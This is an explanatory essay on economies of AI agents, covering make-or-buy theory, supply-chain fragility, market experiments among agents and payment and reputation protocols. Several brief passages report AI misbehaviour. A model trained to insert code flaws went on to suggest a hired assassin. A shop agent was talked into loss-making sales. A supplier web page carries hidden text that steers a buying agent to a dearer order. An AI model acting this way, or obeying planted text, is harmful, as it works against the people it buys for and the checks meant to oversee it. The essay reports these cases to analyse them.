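# Economies of AI agents and how their dealings with human markets could steer AI development

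## What counts as an economy of AI agents

An economy of AI agents is a set of markets in which AI systems trade with one another. One program orders work, another supplies it, and payment follows without a person approving each deal. Small parts of such an economy exist in 2026: AI assistants shop for their users, an AI system manages a boutique in San Francisco, and a crypto exchange has unveiled a marketplace where programs hire programs. Economists and AI laboratories write about a larger economy, in which AI-run businesses buy mainly from other AI-run businesses, but it does not exist yet. They are already interested in it because buyers' spending largely determines what sellers produce, including AI.

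An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on the world, for instance by ordering, paying or signing. A chatbot that only recommends a hotel is not an agent, but the same model becomes one when it is given a web browser, a card number and an instruction to book the hotel. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The principal's instructions can be very broad. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for economists, gives the example of telling an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. To do this, the agent would have to find suppliers, set prices and perhaps hire people. It would in effect be managing an AI-run enterprise, a business in which AI agents make most decisions and do most of the work, whoever owns it. The agent economy is the set of markets in which such agents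 and enterprises trade with one another. The human economy is the remaining markets, in which people, and firms that people direct, make the decisions.

### Markets, prices and supply chains

A market is any arrangement through which buyers and sellers find each other and settle on terms. A price signal is the information they can draw from a price. When computer chips become more expensive, a firm that uses them learns that demand has risen or supply has shrunk, and it has a reason to use fewer chips even if it never learns which. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) reduce the producer's task to selling for more than the inputs cost. A producer who does this normally adds value, as the rest of the system judges value, without needing to understand the whole system.

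A supply chain is a series of businesses, each of which buys from the one before. Suppose a bakery pays an AI bookkeeping service $40 a month. The service pays a specialist agent $10 of that to read invoices, and the specialist pays a data centre $6 for compute, the chips and electricity that train and run AI. If the town stops buying bread and the bakery closes, all three payments stop. Economists call the townspeople's spending on bread final demand, because they buy it for their own use. The bakery's spending on bookkeeping is derived demand, because it exists only while the townspeople want bread. Higher costs can also affect businesses further along the chain. If the compute bill rises from $6 to $11, the specialist loses $1 a month at its old price and has to charge more or stop.

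### Three questions and four cases

Plenty of software already buys things. A warehouse program that reorders screws whenever stock drops below 500 can place orders all night unsupervised, but it is still ordinary automation. We can distinguish this kind of automation from an agent economy by asking three questions.

In the warehouse, a manager decided on the trade by choosing the supplier, the price and the threshold, and the program carries out that decision. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (Yang and Zhai, 2025) distinguishes autonomy as a capability from autonomy as a right, and the right is what matters here. An agent may be able to pick a supplier but lack permission to commit the money.

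Whoever owns the surplus from a trade (the seller's profit and the buyer's saving) chooses what to spend it on next, so ownership of the surplus shapes demand over time.

A chain of transactions can pass through a dozen agents and still have a final buyer who is a person wanting a loaf of bread.

| Case | Who decides on the trade | Who owns the surplus | Who is the final buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
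| Shopping assistant | The agent, within its user's instructions | The user and the merchant, in disputed shares | The user |
| Coding agents inside one company | No trade takes place between the agents | The company | The company's customers |
| AI-run shop with human owners | The agent, with some human checks | The owners | Human shoppers |
| Marketplace where agents hire agents | Agents on both sides | The agents' principals | Whoever wants the finished work |

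Meta's Muse, a personal assistant app, is a current example of the shopping case. The Straits Times' *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies* reports that Muse negotiates deals, completes transactions and makes phone calls for its users, and says the main thing to watch is whether households or firms keep the savings. In Adevărul's *Agenții de inteligență artificială nu mai așteaptă instrucțiuni*, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick describes how Muse noticed that a flight voucher was about to expire and, at his request, contacted American Airlines to extend it. This is useful, but it is one agent dealing with an ordinary company. Choudary (2026), in *Agents*, rightly distinguishes between assistants that give consumers a new way into a familiar market and those that deal directly with sellers' agents. Only the second kind may change how the market works.

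A company's fleet of agents is not an economy, because the agents coordinate without trading, but it is the case most easily mistaken for one. newmoney's *Όταν η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη γίνεται συνάδελφος* reports that some San Francisco start-ups are betting on ten agents for every employee. On Mollick's account in Adevărul, a swarm of OpenAI's agents exchanged about 2.7 million messages while working on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and reached a result in 88 hours. OpenAI set the objectives, groups of agents worked in parallel, and its Codex model passed the best ideas between groups. Internal prices may help with planning, but they would not turn this coordination into trade, because nobody would end up richer or poorer. Miller and Drexler observe that when the user also owns the machines and the software, currency "simply circulates inside the system".

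Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco on 10 April 2026, comes closer. The owners gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit (KTVU, *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). Luna chooses the products and sets the prices (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). It also hired two full-time workers, but their formal employer is Andon Labs, the company behind the experiment (Fortune, 2026). About two weeks after opening, the shop was "limping along" (The Star, *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?*, 2026).

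An earlier experiment by the same company with the AI developer Anthropic shows that such a shop can be far from independent. The model's instructions, which Willison reproduces, began "You are the owner of a vending machine", but the model owned nothing. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an improved version in which the agent still had no access to a payment interface, so that a human would check every purchase, and people delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. Both shops are AI-run enterprises, or nearly so, but they sell to people and therefore trade in the human economy.

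The marketplace is the only case in which agents decide on both sides of the trade. *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* (Ramesh, 2026) describes a blockchain network, a shared ledger of transactions, on which software settles tiny payments and builds a lasting reputation without human involvement. The surplus still goes to people or firms if the agents remain assets of an owner, as Yang and Zhai expect of most agents. The final buyer is harder to trace. An agent that hires a translator for a report its user requested is one step from that user, but an agent that hires a tester for a tool it sells to other agents may be many steps from any person. The launch shows that such payments are possible, but it is little evidence of how much work agents buy from each other.

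### From software markets to AI laboratories

The idea is much older than the technology. According to a survey cited by CommerceNet, it goes back to 1968, when the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland auctioned time on a shared computer. Miller and Drexler gave the fullest early version twenty years later. In their "agoric systems" (from *agora*, Greek for marketplace), every software object, from a small routine to an entire database, pays for the memory and processor time it uses. It then charges these costs to the objects it serves, perhaps with a royalty added. The charges pass from object to object until they reach the person using the computer, so the final buyer is always human.

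Miller and Drexler imagine software that detects when memory consistently costs more inside the system than on the outside market, then leases space for new hardware and buys it as an investment. They also expect programs that can judge results to hire people for problems that need human knowledge. This was a design proposal, and they acknowledged that nobody had built such a system, partly because the overhead of accounting and negotiation outweighs the benefits in small systems. Work continued in computer science. The bibliography in Princeton University's *Robot Markets* lists a 1992 article on Spawn, which Waldspurger and four co-authors called a distributed computational economy.

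*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, considers software that earns a wage rather than software that trades. An em is a computer emulation of a particular human brain. Employers could copy the best worker as cheaply as the worst, so competition among copies would push wages down to roughly the cost of the hardware. The passage that Econlib quoted on the book's release day states two assumptions, that enough ems agree to more copies and that they do not organise to avoid competing with each other. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson adds that all humans would have to retire, though collectively they would be rich, and that the era might last only a year or two.

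Hanson asked what is likely if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it, so the book is a conditional scenario rather than evidence. Its workers, called ems, differ from today's agents in an important way because an em would inherit a person's wants, while a language model is not a copy of any particular person. The copying argument still applies to language models, since anyone with access to a capable model can start a second instance for the price of the compute. A skill that one agent has therefore need not stay scarce.

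By 2025 researchers had working agents to test, and the literature grew quickly. In May Yang and Zhai predicted that most agents would remain proxies for people, and that agents built to secure their own survival would stay rare because they are risky and of little economic use. This is a guess about what developers will want to build, and Yang and Zhai offer no data for it. The first report on Anthropic's *Project Vend*, in which the company's Claude model managed the office shop for about a month, came out in June. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that the world was heading by default toward a vast agent economy with high permeability, their word for how far events there and in the human economy affect each other. The current version of Hadfield and Koh's survey, written for a National Bureau of Economic Research handbook, dates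 from December.

### Why textbook actors are a poor stand-in

Economists have a well-developed theory of markets in which rational actors pursue their own interests. Hadfield and Koh resist simply substituting AI agents for the consumers and firms in that theory, though there is a decent case for doing so. Developers build AI systems to optimise, as the theory assumes consumers and firms do. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments by Mazeika and colleagues in which language models made choices consistent with maximising expected utility, the standard definition of rational choice under risk. Where models depart from the theory, they may do so with biases much like people's.

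Nobody can be sure what an AI agent is optimising. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, then adjust it in several further rounds, and then add filters and usually hidden instructions. When they train it with rewards, the reward never covers every situation, just as a contract between two firms never does. Hadfield and Koh cite Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to slip security flaws into code and found that it also began suggesting a hired assassin as a remedy for marital trouble. In a milder example, the agent running Anthropic's vending-machine shop was told to make a profit, but it let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. An economist who assumed that the shop maximised profit would have predicted the wrong prices. When Anthropic put an AI manager over the agent, the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers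 about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the models' training to be helpful was behind many of these decisions.

AI agents' preferences may also be unstable. Economic theory requires a buyer to rank options in roughly the same order from one day to the next, but Hadfield and Koh cite Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, who dispute whether language models have stable preferences, or ones that developers can reliably steer. Hadfield and Koh add that findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next. Later models could just as well be closer to what the theory assumes.

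The remaining reason is that small differences between agents and people can grow as a market moves toward equilibrium, the state in which no participant wants to change course given what everyone else is doing. Suppose 1,000 people each buy a packet of coffee through an AI assistant. Half prefer brand A and half prefer brand B, and one assistant in ten gets its user's taste wrong. If the mistakes fall evenly, about 50 people on each side get the other brand, and each roaster still sells about 500 packets. Now suppose all the assistants run on one model that is slightly biased toward A, so that only B's drinkers get the wrong brand. A sells 550 packets and B sells 450. The number of people with the wrong coffee falls from 100 to 50, but sales no longer reflect what people prefer. B's roaster sees weak demand and cuts production, even though its drinkers like the coffee as much as ever.

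According to Hadfield and Koh, prices keep reflecting what people want if each consumer is small relative to the market and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If the agents are copies of a single model, their mistakes may not be independent. Bargaining can also produce outcomes people don't want, because each principal gains by making its agent slightly less eager to settle. If all principals do this, deals that would have benefited both sides fall through.

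A sceptic could reply that people don't behave like textbook actors either, yet economists can still study them. This reply has some force against the points about goals and preferences, which mostly reflect how little evidence there is about agents that keep changing. It is weaker against the equilibrium argument, which applies even to quite competent agents if many of them run on copies of a few models. Even where that argument holds, consumers aren't necessarily worse off. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Dai and Koh in which the gap between what people want and what their agents choose lowers market prices, and can leave consumers better off even after accounting for the agents' mistakes.

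Agents are also goods that somebody designs and sells, and an agent's value to its buyer depends on which agents other people have bought. Hadfield and Koh describe an agent that works best alongside others of its own type, so that each sale makes the next one easier, and a rival type that prospers by exploiting it. Neither trait requires the agent to serve its end user well. People who do their own buying can refuse a product that serves them badly, but that check weakens as agents make more of the purchases. The blogger Scott Alexander has imagined the extreme case, in which AI-run companies sell to one another and have no human customers. What decides which AI gets built becomes a practical question well before that point, if agents trade mostly with other agents.

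## Why AI-run enterprises would buy from each other instead of doing everything themselves

AI agents will trade mostly with one another only if the enterprises they run prefer buying services to doing the work themselves, and it isn't obvious that they will. A business that needs invoices read can pay a specialist agent, but it can also start a second copy of the model it already uses. If copying is nearly always cheaper, the agent economy will consist of a few huge organisations that trade little with each other.

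### Coase's explanation of the firm

Economists have puzzled over the human version of this question since the 1930s, asking why firms exist if prices can coordinate production with nobody in charge. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) pointed out that instructions replace prices inside a firm. A workman moves from one department to another because his employer orders him to, not because relative prices have changed.

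Coase's answer is that using a market has costs. Buyers have to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A long-term contract spreads that effort over more work, but the buyer can't foresee exactly what it will want in two years. Employment avoids this problem by leaving the details open. The worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits in return for a wage, so one agreement replaces a long series. Economists now use the term transaction cost for the cost of finding a trading partner, agreeing terms, checking delivery and settling disputes.

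On this account, a firm grows when its managers take over a transaction that could have happened on the market, and shrinks when they return one to the market. They have to organise the work more cheaply than the market would, because otherwise the firm can go back to buying it. Sales taxes also tend to make firms larger, because they apply to purchases from other businesses but not to the same work done inside the firm.

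An AI agent is paid no wage, and its operator can redirect it without renegotiating anything, so there is much less need for an open-ended employment contract. But many enterprises would rent their model from a developer, so even an enterprise that did everything else itself would still be buying its most important input. It would direct the model from task to task, as it would an employee, and pay the developer for its use, as it would a supplier. Coase saw no hard line between a firm and a contract, only differences in how much one party directs the other.

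### Making or buying a single task

An AI-run enterprise may buy from a specialist that is no more capable than it is, because the specialist can spread the cost of learning a task over many customers. Suppose compute costs each of them $1.00 per task, and learning to do the task reliably (test cases, failed attempts, a collection of awkward examples) costs $10,000. The enterprise has 10,000 of these tasks, so learning adds $1.00 to each, for a total of $2.00. The specialist does 50,000 for its customers, so learning adds only $0.20, and it can sell at cost for $1.20.

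If an enterprise can do a task itself for $2.00 or buy it from a specialist for $1.20, it saves money by buying as long as search, checking and payment cost less than the $0.80 difference. When these transaction costs are $0.50, buying costs $1.70 in total, so the enterprise buys. At $0.90, the total rises to $2.10, and the enterprise does the task itself.

| Case | In-house cost | Specialist's price | Search, checking and payment | Total if bought | Cheaper choice |
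|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading is cheap | $2.00 | $1.20 | $0.50 | $1.70 | Buy |
| Trading is dear | $2.00 | $1.20 | $0.90 | $2.10 | Make |
| Trading and in-house work both get $0.40 cheaper | $1.60 | $1.20 | $0.50 | $1.70 | Make |

AI should lower transaction costs, but enterprises won't necessarily buy more, because AI can also make in-house work cheaper. In the last row, trading costs $0.40 less than in the row above, but in-house work costs less too, and the enterprise still does the job itself. The telephone also lowered both kinds of cost. According to AcaWiki's *The nature of the firm*, a summary of Coase's article, inventions like it tend to make firms larger because they make it cheaper to organise work at a distance. But the telephone also makes it easier for managers to contact outside suppliers.

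### The case for many small traders

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that transaction costs are often costs of human labour. Somebody has to learn the prices, haggle, draft the contract and check that the other side keeps to it. AI agents may do all of this at very low marginal cost. An agent can ask dozens of suppliers for quotes at once, or open negotiations months early and keep them going, because it is limited by compute rather than patience. An agent also gives an occasional buyer something like the experience of a company that buys every day.

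If transaction costs fell to $0.05 in the example, the enterprise would buy from any specialist that charged at least six cents less than its in-house cost. Very narrow specialists, perhaps ones that read only Portuguese customs forms, could then stay in business, and supply chains would become longer as each specialist bought whatever others did better. This is the best argument for an economy of many small traders. Shahidi and colleagues predict significant shifts in what firms make and what they buy, but they don't say that firms will shrink.

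They also describe how making trade cheaper can raise the cost of screening offers. When applicants use AI to send hundreds of tailored job applications, employers have to spend more on screening. The same could happen to a buyer of AI services. If 1,000 specialists bid for one task and each bid costs a tenth of a cent to read, the buyer spends $1.00 reading them, more than the $0.80 it could hope to save.

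Early experiments suggest that trading between agents can be cheap but isn't guaranteed to be. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) describes a simulated market for news research in which every participant runs on a small Google model. The market closed 82% of the accuracy gap between the small model working alone and a much larger model. The agents' own computation cost 0.054 cents per task, about a twentieth of the larger model's cost. Including the assessor, a part of the market that does none of the research, raises the total to 0.102 cents. The transaction cost was therefore nearly as large as the cost of the research, and the market was cheap mainly because the research cost so little.

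In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated classic economic experiments with language models in place of people, using a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both post offers. The models approached the equilibrium price more slowly than people do, or never reached it, so the markets allocated goods less efficiently. *MarketBench* (2026) adds that such markets depend on agents pricing their own costs and constraints accurately. A specialist that overrates its chance of success will quote too little and win work it can't do. The buyer then has to check more carefully, which raises the transaction cost again.

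### The case for a few giants

Hadfield and Koh ask what stops a single firm from doing everything. Most of the usual answers concern the limits of human employees, who know more than they can put into words, pass on information slowly, and mostly would rather not work, so somebody has to supervise them. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can try to design them to have no wish to shirk. If that works, a large organisation may lose many of the disadvantages that now limit its growth.

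Because skills are easy to copy, a firm that improves one agent can improve all its others the same day. An agent's work also produces data that the firm can use to train it further, so the firm that does the most work may improve the fastest. Hadfield and Koh cite Farboodi, Koh and Xia on this feedback between automation and data. They think it may be stronger than the well-known advantage companies get from using a lot of customer data to make predictions, which soon runs into diminishing returns. If a firm's costs keep falling as it does more, its rivals find it hard to stay in business.

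The firm may also expand into other industries. An agent trained to negotiate freight contracts may turn out to be good at insurance contracts, and lower coordination costs make it easier for one firm to hold many such skills. In Chen, Elliott and Koh's model, which Hadfield and Koh summarise, firms can merge and pool their capabilities or split up and divide them. As AI lowers the cost of organisation, the model economy switches suddenly from many specialists to a few conglomerates operating across very different industries. This result is theoretical, and nobody has observed such a switch. If it is right, though, a market full of small AI traders would be poor evidence that the small traders will last.

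The incentive argument for one giant company doing everything itself is weaker than it looks. An agent that pursues the wrong goal needs supervision as much as a lazy employee does. Developers also tend to train agents on narrow goals, such as the number of customers served, and two such agents can get in each other's way inside one company. Haupt and colleagues, whom Hadfield and Koh cite, found that agents trained by trial and error cooperated better when they could write formal contracts with each other. A giant company that needed contracts between its own departments would still bear some of the costs of using a market.

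The outcome therefore depends on whether the cost of trading or the cost of organising falls further, and that depends a great deal on whether improvements spread more easily within a firm than between firms. In the example, the specialist had an advantage because it spread $10,000 of learning over more tasks. If the enterprise bought the specialist outright, it could run the same trained agent at $1.20 per task with no transaction cost, and no outside offer at $1.20 could compete unless the larger organisation were expensive to run. Copying favours the giant here because the skill belongs to one owner. If a model developer instead included the skill in its next release and rented it to everybody, the small enterprise could copy it as easily as the giant, and size would bring no advantage on that task. The argument for giants holds only if skills and data can be copied freely inside the firm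 and don't spread outside it.

Each argument may be right about a different part of the economy. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish companies that build their own foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most agents, from companies that adapt other people's. Training a foundation model has high fixed costs, so a few developers could supply thousands of small trading businesses. It would be misleading to call such an economy decentralised just because it has many companies. It is also unclear whether the developers would settle for supplying others, since they could build the best agents themselves and keep them.

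### An auction for the right to act

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at Harvard and MIT, tested whether market rules can organise AI agents without a manager. All the agents in an experiment run on the same unmodified language model and differ only in their prompts, which tell them when to come forward and what to do. Each agent also has a fixed bid and a balance of play money.

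At each step of a task, the agents that judge themselves relevant bid in an auction. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The last agent to act collects the reward if the result is correct. Suppose a planner bids 2, a solver bids 5, a checker bids 6, and the reward is 10. The planner pays its 2 to the system and receives 5 from the solver, a profit of 3. The solver pays 5 and receives 6, and the checker pays 6 and receives 10. If the answer is wrong, the checker loses its 6, and after enough wrong answers it goes bankrupt. The solver then has nobody to buy its work and starts losing money. Rewards and losses therefore pass back along the chain without anyone working out how much each agent contributed. The idea goes back to the "Hayek machine", which Eric Baum developed in the 1990s from Friedrich Hayek's argument that prices convey knowledge scattered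 among many people.

Agents also pay a periodic rent. The system removes those that run out of money and adds new ones, either by varying the prompt of a rich agent or by correcting the prompt of a failed one. The first time a newcomer is eligible, it bids slightly more than the highest rival, which gives it one chance to prove itself, and its bid never changes after that. Agents that bid more than their work is worth go bankrupt, while those that bid too little make money but are soon outbid by newcomers. Qi and colleagues prove that the surviving bids end up just below the value of acting, provided among other things that payoffs are stable and good newcomers keep arriving. In their tests, this fixed rule worked better than letting the language model choose its own bids. An agent therefore decides only whether to enter, and a formula sets its bid. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John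 2026), the Kempner Institute's account of the project, makes the agents sound more like traders than they are by saying that they estimate how well suited they are and bid accordingly.

The researchers deliberately limited each agent to short outputs in the mathematics test and to one of four tools in the finance test. They then compared the trained population with a single agent that had no such limits, or with other systems that improve themselves.

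| Task | Agents in the market | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (Llama-3.1-8B) | 43.9% on average, 57.0% in the best run | 51.9%, one unrestricted agent |
| Financial research | 52.5% on average, 65.0% in the best run | 45.0%, one unrestricted agent |
| Scientific research | 8.5% on average, 20.0% in the best run | 1.8% on average, 5.0% in the best run, a rival system |
| Chip design (energy and delay, lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1, one unrestricted agent |
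| Data-transfer cost (lower is better) | 673 on average | 930, a rival system |

The main result is a rise in mathematics from 15.9% to 57.0%, which John also reports as a win over the single agent, but 57.0% is the best run. The average run reached 43.9%, a large improvement but still below the single unrestricted agent. The finance result is better evidence because even the average run beats the single agent. The auction contributed only a small part of that result, though. Removing it lowered the finance average from 52.5% to 48.0%, whereas removing the corrected replacements for failed agents lowered it to 26.0%. Bankruptcy and replacement seem to have contributed more than bidding. Some of the gain may also come from extra computation, and John reports that the team has not yet compared the approaches on equal computing budgets.

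The experiment shows very little about separate firms. The populations were small, 10 to 17 agents, and nobody could spend the money. One research team owned everything, and it switched off payments when it tested the trained population. Coase describes a similar arrangement in a department store, where counters bid against each other for floor space but still belong to one firm. If auctions like these turn out to coordinate agents well, a conglomerate could run them between its own departments, which would lower the cost of being large.

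Qi and colleagues also added a generalist agent with access to all the finance tools, to see whether it would take over. Its copies multiplied briefly and then fell back to one, while some groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents. This suggests that narrow prompts work better than broad ones, at least on this task and with this model. It doesn't show that giant companies would lose out, because one company can own any number of narrow agents. The theoretical part of the work is more relevant to firms. It shows that payments within a coalition of agents cancel out, so the coalition survives as long as it makes money from outsiders, even if some of its members would go bankrupt alone, just as a firm can survive with loss-making departments.

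### Why long supply chains can fail abruptly

If transaction costs fall and enterprises buy more of what they need, supply chains get deeper. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2022) shows that deep chains can go from working well to hardly working at all after a small change. In its model, each firm needs *m* different custom-made inputs and has *n* possible suppliers for each. Every link between a firm and a supplier works with probability *x*, independently of the others. A link may fail because, for example, a shipment is late or the supplier misunderstood the order.

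Let *r* be the probability that a firm can produce. A given supplier is useful only if it can produce and the link to it works, which has probability *xr*. All *n* suppliers of an input let the firm down with probability (1 − *xr*)ⁿ, so at least one delivers with probability 1 − (1 − *xr*)ⁿ. The firm needs this to happen for all *m* inputs. In a very deep chain its suppliers are in the same position as the firm itself, so they have the same *r*, and therefore

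*r* = (1 − (1 − *xr*)ⁿ)ᵐ.

With two inputs and two suppliers for each, dividing both sides by *r* and writing *u* for *xr* gives 1/*x* = *u*(2 − *u*)². For probabilities between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is at most 32/27, which it reaches when *u* is 2/3. The equation therefore has no positive solution if *x* is below 27/32, or about 84%. Reliability is 64/81, about 79%, when *x* is exactly 27/32, and drops to zero just below that point.

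Chain depth matters because problems accumulate from link to link. Extra links do almost no harm when each one works 90% of the time. At 80%, a short chain still seems reliable, so an enterprise that tested only its immediate suppliers would have little reason to worry.

| Steps of made-to-order supply | Firms able to produce, links 90% reliable | Firms able to produce, links 80% reliable |
|---|---|---|
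| 1 | 98% | 92% |
| 5 | 97% | 74% |
| 10 | 97% | 42% |
| 15 | 97% | under 0.1% |

Elliott and colleagues find that firms left to themselves may end up at the point where a small loss of reliability makes production collapse. A firm that pays for more reliable links also helps its customers and their customers, but it earns nothing from most of that benefit, so it spends too little. A planner who counted all the benefits would never choose to be so close to collapse. This sudden collapse doesn't occur in simple production, where each firm depends on risky supply for at most one input.

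Agents could make such chains either safer or more dangerous, depending largely on how standard the work is. Cheap trading adds steps, but it also makes extra suppliers easier to arrange. A third supplier for each input would lower the threshold from 84% to about 65%. If an agent can replace a failed supplier with any of a hundred others within seconds, the input is hardly made to order any more, and the model no longer describes it well.

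A third supplier helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the others, and Elliott and colleagues assume that link failures are independent. This is doubtful for AI suppliers, since copies of one model may all make the same mistake, as the coffee-buying assistants did. Suppose an enterprise has a supplier and a backup for an input, and each fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, the enterprise goes without the input 1% of the time. If both run on the same model and fail together, because the model is down or misreads a clause, the enterprise goes without 10% of the time, the same as with no backup. In a supply chain with three steps, where each firm needs two inputs, such shared failures reduce the share of firms able to produce from 97% to 23%.

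That last figure is based on the assumption that each pair of suppliers fails independently. If every firm in the chain depends on the same model, and only that model's outages stop production, all of them can produce 90% of the time, however long the chain is. The rest of the time, they all stop at once, and no firm has a working supplier to switch to.

These risks belong in the make-or-buy calculation. The enterprise in the example saved $0.30 per task by buying. If a failed task costs it $20, buying stops being worthwhile once it raises the failure rate by more than 1.5 percentage points. But doing the work in-house does not protect against a shared fault if the in-house agents run on the same model as the supplier's. A backup on a different model does protect against it, even if the backup costs a little more or works slightly less well.

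## How one agent orders work from another

The make-or-buy comparison used a single figure for search, checking and payment, but software does some of these jobs much better than others. Suppose an AI-run design firm is planning boxes for a new brand of tea. Its agent needs 2,000 pictures of existing tea boxes, each labelled with main colour and style, and can spend about $60.

### From search to agreed terms

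The agent can start by searching a catalogue. Coinbase, a crypto exchange, runs one called Bazaar for services that take automatic payment. In June 2026 it listed 25,163 services on Base, a blockchain that began at Coinbase. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced these listings to only 811 payment addresses. Templates from two websites accounted for more than three quarters of the listings, and only 249 of the addresses had ever earned as much as $10. The researchers also sent a request to each of the 910 web hosts behind the catalogue, and 474 replied with a live demand for payment.

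The design firm's agent could therefore spend much of its search on shops that are no longer operating. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) sets out plans for a platform called Agentverse and proposes a search engine that ranks agents by capability, reputation, price and availability. Until something like that works well, a person who knows the field will probably draw up a better shortlist than the agent.

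An agent can easily get the price of a standard service, because the supplier's server returns it in reply to a request. A custom data set has no list price. Bazaar has an option for prices that vary with the work, but only 259 listings used it, and 185 of those belonged to one address that had never settled a payment. For a custom job, the agents would have to exchange quotes as messages.

They also have to agree on terms, such as whether a cream box counts as white or yellow and how many wrong labels the supplier can deliver before the price drops. Two agents can write a long contract at very little cost, but somebody has to decide how much the buying agent may commit. Under AP2, a protocol that Google developed, the owner signs a "mandate" in advance that defines what the agent can do, under what conditions and within what limits. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap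 holding AI agents back* estimates that each manual approval costs 3 to 10 cents, valuing a person's time at $25 an hour. That is more than the price of a one-cent request but trivial for a $60 order. A sensible owner might let the agent buy small items under a mandate but approve the data set personally.

A mandate doesn't protect the firm from a bad decision by its agent. As Splunk's *The Agent Economy* points out, a validly signed mandate may not reflect real intent, because an attacker can manipulate the agent before it pays. For example, a supplier's web page might contain hidden text telling agents to choose the $79 version. If the mandate allows orders up to $80, the payment would still be properly authorised.

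### What the protocols cover

A protocol is a set of rules that lets programs from different makers work together. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main protocols for communication, MCP and A2A. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain investigators TRM Labs, describes the main protocols for payment.

| Protocol | What it covers | What it leaves open |
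|---|---|---|
| MCP (Anthropic) | How an agent connects to tools and data | Whether the tool's provider deserves trust |
| A2A (Google) | How agents find each other, exchange messages and track a task | Whether the other agent is honest or competent |
| AP2 (Google) | Whether the user authorised a purchase | Whether the purchase is what the user wanted |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI and Stripe) | How a user buys from a merchant inside a conversation with an assistant | How one agent commissions custom work from another |
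| x402 (Coinbase) | How software pays for something in the course of a web request | Whether the thing is any good, and how to get the money back |

Splunk says the payment protocols complement each other more than they compete, and a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* reports that Google has embedded x402 in its own protocol. The design firm could send its brief through A2A, prove its authority through AP2 and pay through x402.

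x402 takes its name from a long-unused web status code, 402, which means "Payment Required". The buyer's software asks for a file, and the supplier's server answers with this code and a price. The software then repeats the request with a signed authorisation to transfer that amount, usually in USDC, a stablecoin (a digital token pegged to the dollar). A company called a facilitator checks the authorisation, records the transfer on a blockchain and pays the network fee. The server then sends the file. No person has to approve anything, though a developer normally put the money in the agent's wallet in the first place.

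### Why checking is harder than paying

Checking a payment is easy because there is a right answer that any computer can work out. The computer checks whether the signature is valid and whether the amount and recipient match the order. A facilitator can do this in about a second without knowing anything about tea.

Checking the labels takes the design firm time or compute. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 labels, or 5%, are wrong. If the agent checks 20 at random, it has a 36% chance of seeing no mistakes. With about 60 checks, the chance falls to 5%. But one mistake doesn't show that the supplier broke the contract if it allows 2% errors. To tell a supplier with 2% errors from one with 5%, and be wrong no more than one time in twenty either way, the agent would need to check over 300 labels, about a sixth of the order.

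This calculation assumes that the agent can recognise a wrong label. An agent that runs on the same model as the supplier may make the same mistakes, in which case the data set will pass no matter how many labels the agent checks. The firm may need a designer to check the style labels, which are partly a matter of taste.

Under x402, the buyer authorises payment before it sees what it has bought. That is fine for a one-cent query, since a bad answer costs one cent. For a $60 order, the firm would prefer escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the buyer accepts the work. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counted 168,506 authorised payments and only 70 refunds in August in one escrow system for merchants on Base. But someone still has to decide when escrow software should release the money. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* proposes contracts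 in code that enforce service terms automatically. This would work well for a promise that a server stays online, which software can measure, but not for a dispute about whether cream is white.

If the labels are bad and the supplier won't correct them, the firm has few options. *Agents can now do real business, not just make payments*, in which the crypto exchange OKX promotes its own protocol, says that payments under existing protocols are final. The firm's owner would have to pursue the supplier's owner, and may not be able to identify them. Hodge notes that registering who owns an agent's address is voluntary and that most participants don't do it.

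### Reputation that anyone can buy

When a buyer can't check quality or recover its money, it has to rely on the supplier's record. ERC-8004, a standard that launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, provides for public records through a registry of agents and a registry of reviews. The design includes a third registry for independent checks of agents' work, but Xiong and colleagues found no live version of it on the three blockchains they studied.

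The findings about the other two are discouraging. In the table, a "Sybil" reviewer is one of a group of accounts that seem to act together, often because one person controls them all.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents, to 13 May 2026 | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
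| Rated agents left with no valid review after removing Sybils' reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or damaging a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

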